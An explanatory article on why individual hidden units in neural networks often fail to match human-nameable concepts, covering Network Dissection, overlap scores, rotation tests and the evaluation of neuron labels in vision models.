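# Why hidden units in neural networks often resist human-nameable labels, and how this changes as networks grow more complex

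## Hidden units, named concepts and what a match between them would mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the word "dog", by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements called units. Engineers choose how the units connect, and a training procedure then adjusts the strength of every connection until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The finished network may work well even though nobody wrote its rules or can state how it works. One of the oldest ways to find out is to examine the units one at a time, see what kind of input makes each respond, and name it accordingly, for example as a dog unit, a wheel unit or a past-tense unit. Some units are easy to name this way, but a great many are not. Finding out whether the share of hard-to-name units grows as networks become deeper, wider and more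 densely connected requires measurement.

### Units, layers and activations

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives the example of a unit that receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over connections with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.666. The function in this example replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring unit receives the same three numbers over connections with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its activation is zero because the total is negative.

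Units form layers, and each layer computes its activations from earlier ones. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the units in between are called hidden, although anyone who runs the program can read their activations. Most papers call these units "neurons". In an image network, a hidden unit is usually a channel, a single set of weights applied at every position in the image to produce a map of activations. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi count each dimension of a language model component's output as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons for one layer of the base version of BERT.

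Nobody decides what a hidden unit is for. The training data specify the correct output for each input but not the states of the units in between, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) define hidden units this way in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their training procedure starts with small random weights, runs the examples through the network, and measures the squared difference between actual and desired outputs. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers it. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, a hidden unit has whatever weights helped reduce the error. In perceptrons, an older type of network, people had wired the intermediate elements by hand and so knew what each one did.

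A person therefore has to supply any name afterwards. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses "emergent" for concepts that arise in training without a designer building them in, and that need not match the classes the network learns to output. In labelling, a named concept is a category that people have a word for and can mark in data. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires only that at least one person uses a human concept and can communicate effectively about it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define "concept" more widely, as a distinct and reusable unit of information, and add that it may have no natural description in human terms. A unit could respond with perfect regularity to something that fits this wider definition but not Freiesleben's.

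### Exclusive-or, solved two ways

The exclusive-or problem is a small example of a label that works. Two inputs, A and B, are each on (1) or off (0), and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is on. A network without hidden units cannot do this, because A and B would each have to raise the output enough to turn it on, and both together would raise it even further when it should be off.

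Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR of two inputs, A and B. Both units receive A and B with weights of +1. The first turns on when its total exceeds 0.5, which takes at least one active input, so it computes OR. The second turns on when its total exceeds 1.5, which takes both, so it computes AND. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's activation from the OR unit's and turns on when the result exceeds 0.5.

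The network can give the same answers with different weights. Suppose one hidden unit receives A with weight +1 and B with weight −1, the other has these signs reversed, and each turns on when its total input exceeds 0.5. The first unit is then on only for A without B, and the second only for B without A. The output unit adds the two activations.

| A | B | OR unit | AND unit | "A only" unit | "B only" unit | Output of either network |
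|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR–AND network, each unit is on for exactly the inputs that fit its label. In the other network, neither unit is a good match for OR, because each is on for only one of the three inputs where OR holds. No combination of the two units can recover OR or AND either, because the inputs "both off" and "both on" produce identical activations, and nothing later in the network could tell them apart. The labels therefore depend on the particular weights and can't be worked out from the task alone.

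Training does produce this kind of variety. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer chapter from the same period, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wired an exclusive-or network by hand. It had direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit that came on when both inputs were on. They then trained a network of the same shape. After 558 passes through the four input patterns, the trained network's hidden unit came on when neither input was on.

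Their most telling case is a network that distinguishes a block letter T from a block letter C, in any position and any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three patch of squares, and all the units shared one set of weights, so each run produced a single type of detector. In one run, the units responded to the protruding stem of the T and stayed off for every C. In another, they responded to diagonal bars, and a T activated five units while a C activated three. In the most common solution, every unit was on unless part of the letter touched its patch. Because a C is more compact, it switched off 20 units, while a T switched off 21. "T detector" is a fair name for a unit that responds to the stem, but it doesn't fit any unit in this last network, even though the network as a whole separates the letters.

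### Local and distributed coding

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, since the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge. Labelling units one by one works best if networks use local representations, or nearly so.

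Their main argument for distributed coding was efficiency. Suppose *n* units must record where a point lies in a space of *k* dimensions. A local code divides the space into *n* separate cells with one unit for each, and its accuracy along any line grows only with the *k*-th root of *n*. In a distributed code, each unit covers a large round zone of radius *r*, and the zones overlap heavily. The set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the border of a zone, so accuracy depends on how many borders a line through the space meets, which is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each unit less precise but multiplies the accuracy of the whole set by 32. The advantage disappears when the space contains many points at once, because each zone then contains several of them. The argument shows that vague units can be efficient, but not that training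 will produce them.

A small simulation in the same chapter gives some evidence that it can. The network linked the spellings of 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen "meanings" (sets of active output units) through 20 hidden units. It had enough hidden units for a local code, with one unit per word, but training did not produce one. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. When Hinton and his co-authors removed a single hidden unit, errors rose slightly on several words, and no word was lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

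Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, also found nameable units. He trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. Each person was represented by one active input unit out of 24, so the input carried no information about age or nationality. The next layer had only six units for the person. After the network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, one of these six units mainly separated English from Italian people. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Hinton tested two trained copies of the network on the four facts he had held back. One got all four right, and the other got three.

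That code is distributed for some concepts and mostly local for others. Colin is represented by a pattern over six units, while nationality is represented mostly by one. None of the six units recorded the person's sex, a category that people would think of at once. Hinton suggests this is probably because every relationship word in the set already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman whoever's aunt she is), so the sex of the person in the question was of no use.

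Hinton also proposed describing such a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than claiming that it means "old". Each unit then splits the people into two sets, with some borderline cases, and a unit is useful if its split makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. On this view, to label a unit is to claim that its set matches one that already has a name.

The family-tree network was a favourable case because it had a narrow layer and Hinton had adjusted the training rule to make the weights easier to read. Rumelhart and colleagues warned that the simple interpretations in their own chapter were not typical, and that hidden units are much more often "not readily interpreted", especially when a network has more of them than the task requires. They gave no count, so this is an impression from training many small networks. Their example is a network that adds two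 two-digit binary numbers. It needs only two hidden units, one for each carry. In a run with three, one unit came on when neither number had a 1 in its last digit, another came on when the sum was below two, and they called the conditions for the third "more complex". Yet their own table of activations shows the third unit on for exactly the ten input pairs that add up to less than four. They missed this simple description, so some of the difficulty in labelling hidden units comes from the people examining them.

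### When a unit represents a concept

A unit that is active at the right moments may still play no part in the answer. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that a part of a model represents a learned concept:

- Coactivation: the part is active on instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the model's prediction.

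A unit that is always on would satisfy the coactivation condition as literally stated. Freiesleben's account of concepts rules out such a unit, because on that account a concept applies to some things and not to others, and a unit that stands for it should be equally selective.

Both units of the OR–AND network pass. Fixing the AND unit at zero makes the network wrongly output 1 when both inputs are on but leaves its other three outputs correct, so the unit's only contribution is the exception for that case. With the OR unit fixed at zero, the network always outputs 0.

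A unit can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a third hidden unit with the same incoming weights as the AND unit and an outgoing weight of zero matches AND on every input, but removing it changes nothing. If the copy instead has the same outgoing weight as the original, removing either one leaves all four answers correct, because the other is enough. A test that removes one unit at a time would therefore find no AND unit, although there are two. Freiesleben's definition can handle this because a "part" may be a combination of units, and the pair together meets the conditions. The case is still awkward for anyone who wants one name per unit.

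Freiesleben regards perfect representation as the exception, so in real networks both conditions, coactivation and functional role, hold to a degree, and someone has to decide what degree is enough. The two conditions also require different tests. Matching procedures provide evidence only about coactivation. Network Dissection, for example, compares the image regions where a channel is active with the regions where a concept appears. Testing functional role requires ablation, in which researchers remove a unit or fix its activation and observe the output.

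### Two meanings of "probing"

The word "probing" covers two kinds of method in this literature, which Sajjad and colleagues distinguish. They can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. Unit labelling measures how often a single unit's activity coincides with the presence of a concept. A layer probe is a small classifier trained to detect the concept from many activations at once, typically a whole layer's. Barez and colleagues describe the usual layer probe as a lightweight model, often a logistic regression.

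No hidden unit in the OR–AND network matches the concept "exactly one input is on", but a layer probe would read that concept without error by subtracting the AND unit's activation from the OR unit's, as the output unit does. A successful layer probe therefore shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether any single unit matches the concept. Conversely, Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods that treat each unit independently cannot find a group of units that carries a concept jointly.

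Feucht and Bau describe "sparse" probes, classifiers that may read only *k* units. The two activities overlap when *k* is one, because the classifier's accuracy is then a score for a single unit. Scoring a unit against a named concept, with or without a classifier, requires a labelled probe dataset: inputs on which people or another model have marked where the concept occurs.

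## How a unit is matched to a named concept

People can name the units of an image network by looking at the pictures that activate each one most, but this takes too long for networks with thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the work with a procedure of the same name, which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) calls perhaps the first automated method for describing single units in vision models. Later methods have changed nearly every part of this procedure, but they still mostly take one unit at a time and look for the words that best fit its activity.

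### Network Dissection step by step

The procedure needs a labelled probe dataset, and Bau and colleagues made one called Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) by combining five existing image collections. Most of its annotations mark individual pixels, though scene and texture labels cover the whole picture. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten sample images. A pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The final dataset has 1,197 named concepts, including objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and 11 colours. On average, a scene label has 38 sample images and a colour has 59,250.

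Every unit goes through the same steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the trained network and record the unit's activation map for each, a coarse grid with one activation per position.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly (bilinear interpolation). Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
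4. Compare the marked pixels with the annotations for each of the 1,197 concepts and calculate an overlap score.
5. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The overlap score is intersection over union (IoU). For unit *k* and concept *c* it is

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

where *M*ₖ(*x*) is the set of pixels in image *x* where the unit is above its threshold, and *L*꜀(*x*) is the set of pixels annotated with the concept. The numerator counts pixels that are in both sets, and the denominator counts pixels that are in at least one. Both sums run over the whole dataset, except that they leave out images with no labels of the concept's type. A photograph that nobody has checked for textures, for example, can't count against a texture label.

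Suppose a dataset has 1,000 fully annotated images of 10,000 pixels each, for a total of 10 million pixels. Suppose also that a unit's activation exceeds its threshold on 0.5% of those pixels, or 50,000.

| Concept | Pixels with the concept | Of these, pixels where the unit is active | Pixels with either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 40,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 0.200 |
| ceiling | 400,000 | 20,000 | 430,000 | 0.047 |
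| wheel | 30,000 | 1,000 | 79,000 | 0.013 |

The procedure labels the unit a lamp detector, even though more of its active area lies on ceilings than on lamps. Its precision (the share of the active area that shows the concept) is 30% for "lamp" and 40% for "ceiling". Its recall (the share of the concept's area where the unit is active) is 37.5% for "lamp" but only 5% for "ceiling". The 380,000 ceiling pixels where the unit is inactive lower the IoU for "ceiling". "Ceiling" still scores above the cut-off, but the procedure keeps only the top label, so the results omit this match.

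Fixing the active area at 0.5% also limits which concepts can be matched to a unit. In this example, a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can't score above 0.04, even if the unit's entire active area lies inside it. A concept that covers fewer than 2,000 pixels can't either, even if the unit is active on all of them.

Bau and colleagues score a layer by counting its "unique detectors", meaning the different concepts that label at least one unit, so ten units labeled "lamp" add only one to the count. They used this score to compare networks of different depth and design.

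### What human raters thought of the labels

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team tested the labels on AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, in a version trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. For an earlier study, three people had written a short phrase for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. Paid online raters first decided whether these phrases were valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if its phrase passed. Raters then saw 15 images with the regions that most activated the unit highlighted, together with either the human phrase or the automatic label. Without knowing where the words came from, they answered yes or no to whether the words described most of the regions.

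| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 (highest) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns cover only the interpretable units. In the highest layer, 71% of 194 is about 138, so a little over half of all 256 units had both a valid human description and an acceptable automatic label. In the lowest layer, about 21 of 96 units had both.

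Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the lowest layer to Broden, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. Automatic labels for texture units also did poorly in the fifth layer, where raters accepted only 39% of them, compared with 75% for object units. Raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for texture units in that layer. Sometimes the human phrase and the automatic label were different descriptions of the same thing. For one unit in the fourth layer, the human phrase was "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk".

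This check tests precision among the strongest activations, because raters saw only images that strongly activated the unit. A unit that responds to a few lamps and ignores most others would pass as a lamp detector. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that ratings of this kind don't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad.

A result that doesn't depend on raters also supports the labels. Bau and colleagues dissected a network that had learned to add colour to grey photographs. The procedure found almost no colour detectors in this network, which had received only colourless images as input.

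### Low scores and a low cut-off

Freiesleben is less impressed by the method after looking at the numbers. Even the best examples from Bau and colleagues reach an IoU of only about 0.3. He finds their cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low, and they give no reason for it. Only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors in their comparison. Many of the concepts that do match are matched by several units, up to 37 for "airplane".

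The 30% figure indicates a closer match than it seems to, because IoU penalizes both the area a unit wrongly includes and the area it misses. If two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.30, each covers 46% of the other. A unit's outline is also blurry. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, another image network, the activation map is a 14 by 14 grid, which the procedure stretches over the whole picture. Even a network built specifically to outline objects scored low on this measure. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used such a network in place of human annotations, and its mean IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

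Their 2020 paper also describes a unit that detects its concept fairly well despite a low score. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then used the unit's peak activation alone to separate airliners and warplanes from the other classes in ImageNet, a different image collection. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. So the unit was much better at detecting whether an image contained an airplane than at tracing the airplane's outline. This single, presumably well-chosen example doesn't show that other units with scores near 9% are as good.

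The objection to the cut-off is harder to answer. Two regions of equal size reach an IoU of 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their area, so a unit can get a label even if more than nine-tenths of its active area lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues reply that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit deserves its label.

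The unmatched concepts seem to mean less. A network that sorts scenes has no obvious need for a unit for every word in Broden, and the labels it does have could still be right. But the unmatched concepts do count against the broader idea that networks store the human concepts they learn in single units, which is Freiesleben's main target. A unit can also score badly because it matches an ordinary concept that Broden lacks, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge.

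At least some of the 37 airplane units match the concept well, rather than just passing a low cut-off. Zhou and colleagues report airplane detectors in ResNet with an IoU above 0.25, which is high for this method. In a 152-layer ResNet, they also found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units per object class and the average IoU of those units. But the label the 37 units share can't explain how they differ from one another.

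### Are single units special?

Matching units to concepts assumes that a unit is the right thing to label. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, and one could calculate endless other numbers from them, for example by multiplying each activation by a randomly chosen weight and adding up the results. If such random mixtures fit named concepts as well as the units do, the units are no more suitable for labeling than the mixtures are.

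*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared individual units with random mixtures of units in the same layer. For a given unit or mixture, the researchers picked out the images that produced the highest activation, using images the network had not trained on. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a rounded lower stroke, while the top images for one mixture were nearly all 5s. The sets of images looked as coherent for mixtures as for single units, and a repeat with AlexNet and photographs gave the same impression. The paper suggested that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

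They judged this by eye and printed only a handful of examples. They also looked only at the very top of each ranking, and noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on other inputs. They still showed that a coherent set of top images is not evidence that a unit is special, because a random mixture of units can produce one too.

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to examine the same question. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's highest convolutional layer, which replaces each activation with a mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information. With two units, for instance, a 45-degree rotation replaces activations *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, from which *a* and *b* can be recovered. But if *a* tracks lamps and *b* tracks wheels, each new number depends on both lamps and wheels.

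After the rotation, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost detectors. The rest of the network could work as before if it first undid the rotation. They also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated activations directly. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

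The two findings are compatible, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. In the rotated layer, the best mixture for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, and Szegedy and colleagues would have seen only those images. But over the whole dataset, the mixture's IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

The rotation test therefore shows that units in this layer line up with Broden's concepts far more often than chance would produce. But it compares units only with random mixtures, so a carefully chosen mixture might still fit "lamp" better than any unit does. It also doesn't explain what the many units without a good match are doing. The rotated layer performed well even though its units matched concepts poorly, so a layer can perform well without units that are easy to label.

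The result doesn't hold for every layer of every network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. The number of interpretable units fell in an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed the same in a modified ResNet that had no activation function (the fixed function that turns a unit's total into its activation) at the rotated outputs. It rose in ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also has no activation function at this point. Before rotation, the last two networks had far fewer interpretable units than the first.

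The activation function is probably what can distinguish units from mixtures of units, because it acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative totals to zero. Without it, the next layer's weights can compensate for any rotation, so training has little tendency to favor one set of mixtures over another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for layers where something in the design singles out the units, and adds that this encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. Where a layer has no such function, labelling its units may be no better than labelling random mixtures of them.

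Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of detectors. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its activations as it learns, but they didn't test this directly.

### Image-unit labelling in 2025 and 2026

The original form of Network Dissection is now mainly a reference point. Researchers first replaced its human annotations. In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network (one that outlines objects in images) to mark 1,825 concepts, and raised the active area from 0.5% to 1%. The segmentation network could still only mark concepts it had been trained on.

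La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed this restriction by using a newer kind of segmentation model that tries to outline whatever the user types in. They also build on two earlier changes to the labels. A label can be a formula of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Each unit gets five labels, one for each range of activation from weakest to strongest, because Network Dissection's threshold ignores all but the strongest activations.

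La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 512 units of an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with outlines from the model and 0.070 with human annotations. Replacing the annotators therefore did not lower the score, but both scores are low, even for labels that can combine three concepts. The weakest range scored much higher, at 0.212, but they warn that labels there are often uninformative formulas that the search settles on when nothing really fits.

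The choice of annotator also affects the name. For the strongest range, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences were trivial, such as a unit labeled "cdplayer" in one version and "videoplayer" in the other. In other cases, both labels were rough approximations of a visual pattern that no concept on the list described.

Other current methods don't use outlines and have a language model suggest the concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general description, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. One unit's label changed from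 "pool table" to "weightlifting". For about a quarter of the units, the final label was a concept the language model had proposed rather than a class name from the starting vocabulary. Without outlines, the score measures only how strongly a unit responds to a concept, not where in the image it responds.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds images that resemble a unit's top images but activate it only weakly, which helps separate what the unit responds to from things that tend to appear alongside it. The prompts in *AnyBottle* (2026) let a language model run up to 25 rounds of experiments on a unit before it must choose a label. If the unit responds to several distinct concepts, the model must list them all, joined by "OR".

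## Why a high match score can go with a wrong label

The methods described so far all keep the label with the best score. A wrong label can still score well, and the simplest reason is that most concepts are rare.

A unit can look like a good Monarch butterfly detector even when few of the photographs that activate it show a Monarch. Suppose a collection holds 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241 show Monarchs, and a unit is active on 95% of the Monarch photographs and 10% of the others. The unit is then active on about 1,179 Monarch photographs and 72,030 others, so only 1.6% of the photographs that activate it show a Monarch. For that share to reach one half, the unit could be active on no more than about 0.16% of the other photographs.

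Whether this problem is visible depends on the score. The unit activates for 95% of the photographs that show the labeled concept and correctly stays inactive for 90% of the others, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 92.5%. Its IoU, counting whole photographs instead of pixels, is 0.016. The airplane unit in VGG-16, whose balanced accuracy is 85.6%, has the same weakness. If its error rate is the same for photographs with and without airplanes, and 2 photographs in 1,000 show airplanes, then about 1.2% of the photographs that activate it show one. That is six times the share in the whole collection, so the unit carries information about airplanes, but "airplane" is a poor description of what activates it.

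### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

The butterfly counts come from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), in which Gale, Martin and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 of the 256 units in the highest convolutional layer. In the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each, they examined 2,738 and 2,239 units. For every unit, they compared several measures of how selective it is for a single object class.

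| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of one class activates the unit more than any other image does | No unit qualifies |
| Precision in the top 60 | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class | Above 0.9 for 14 units in fc7 |
| Mean-activation selectivity | Mean activation inside the class minus the mean outside it, divided by their sum | Above 0.9 for 1,487 units in fc7 |
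| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any other image does | 0.08 at most |
| Maximum informedness | Recall minus the false-positive rate, at the best threshold | 0.91 at most |
| Precision at that threshold | Share of the active images that belong to the class | 0.04 at most |

Unit 1199 in fc6 can score highly as a Monarch detector even though the label describes it poorly. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 98%. An earlier paper from Zhou's group required only 75% for an object detector. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs. The rest are spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 of them don't activate it at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of maximum informedness (0.82) includes most of the Monarchs, but nearly all the photographs above it show something else.

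The unit with the highest informedness in Gale and colleagues' study is another Monarch unit. They report its share of false alarms as over 99%, but their other figures imply about 98% at most, because an informedness of 0.91 means the false-positive rate can be no higher than 9%. This correction doesn't affect their conclusion.

Mean-activation selectivity misleads in a different way, because many units have an activation of zero on most images. The average outside the class is then tiny, so even a weak average inside it gives a high score. A unit activated by only one image gets a perfect score of 1 for that image's class. The unit with the highest score in fc7 scored 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to the class.

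The same study also checked labels from Network Dissection. It took 49 units in three networks that the procedure had labelled "bus", with IoU scores from 0.04 to 0.17, and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes. Precision among each unit's top 100 images ranged from zero to 58%. In one network, the unit with the highest IoU had no images from the bus classes among its top 100. The test may understate precision, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, so a street scene with a bus in it could count as an error. Also, 58% is almost 200 times the bus classes' share of the collection. Even so, an IoU above the cut-off doesn't guarantee that a unit responds most strongly to its named concept.

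For each unit, the researchers generated 100 synthetic pictures that activate it strongly. Five or six volunteers looked at each set and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of them said yes for 4.3% of the units in the highest convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in fc6. For output units, which are trained to respond to named classes, the figure was 59.3%. The percentages for hidden units understate how many of them people can describe, because the researchers told volunteers to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. In the version of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied, raters accepted human descriptions for three-quarters of the units in the highest convolutional layer.

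Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. One could reserve the term for perfect units, or extend it to any unit that, at some threshold, responds to more than half of a class and mostly to members of that class. They consider 8% recall at perfect precision too low to qualify. They also accept that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. A label for that feature might fit the unit well, but the study scored only whole object classes.

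### Scores that miss half of the errors

Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of a unit that is active on pets to explain why many common scores fail. In a collection of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
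| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three scores, only IoU singles out the right label, "pet". "Pet" and "animal" have the same precision, because everything that activates the unit is both. "Dog" and "cat" have the same recall as "pet", because the unit is active on every dog and every cat.

The paper swaps the usual meanings of precision and recall because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, whereas most work treats the unit as a detector of the concept. Its "recall" is what Gale and colleagues call precision, and vice versa. The table above uses the usual meanings.

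The pets example suggests two tests for any score, both starting with a unit and a label that fits it. The missing-labels test deletes each mark of the concept with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to randomly chosen inputs until the number of marks doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated units that match their concept exactly.

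Only five of 18 scores passed:

- IoU
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
- the area under the precision–recall curve

Two metrics were borderline and eleven failed. Precision alone did not fall for any unit in the extra-labels test. Recall alone failed the missing-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both tests.

Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. If an ideal unit is active on exactly the 1,241 Monarchs, and another 1,241 random photographs are wrongly marked as Monarchs, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. The paper computes balanced accuracy by averaging the share of active photographs that are marked and the share of inactive ones that are not. This score falls only from 1 to 0.9991, because the 1,241 errors are a tiny fraction of the 720,295 inactive photographs. For concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs,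 every score except precision passed the extra-labels test.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement. They also compared the scores on units whose correct label they already knew, such as output units. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. IoU did somewhat worse, probably because it reduces each activation to "on" or "off".

Precision is popular partly because someone only has to label the few inputs that activate the unit most. A common compromise for language models is to score a label on a mixture of these top inputs and random ones. Correlation fails the extra-labels test under this sampling, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues (2023) found low F1 scores for labels that had scored well on such a mixture.

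Methods that fetch or generate pictures of a concept have the opposite flaw, because they measure only recall. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, confirm a label if at least 80% of the images that Google returns for it activate the unit. By this rule they confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units in a scene classifier. One unit was labeled "cars" because 97.5% of the car images activated it. But the unit is also active on many other things. On a separate set of images, its mean activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for images fetched with other labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They ran this second comparison for every confirmed unit, and 29 of the 32 passed.

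A recall check can still catch plainly wrong labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit whose top images suggested two labels, one about small round whiskers and one about dense curly hair. The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

Labels based on top images also leave out most of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of a 50-layer ResNet to zero in turn and measured how much the network's results changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. Strongly activating images therefore matter more than others, but most of the effect comes from the rest. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Zimmermann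 and colleagues (2023) found that people also struggle to interpret these weaker activations.

### Picking the best of 306,432 scores

Even a sound score becomes less trustworthy when it is the highest of many. Network Dissection compares each of the 256 units in AlexNet's highest layer with 1,197 concepts, which gives 306,432 scores. Suppose a unit matched none of the concepts, and its scores were noise that followed a bell curve. The highest of its 1,197 scores would average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. A single score that high would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries, so it would look like strong evidence to anyone who didn't know about the other 1,196. If every unit's scores were noise, the highest score in the layer would average about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean.

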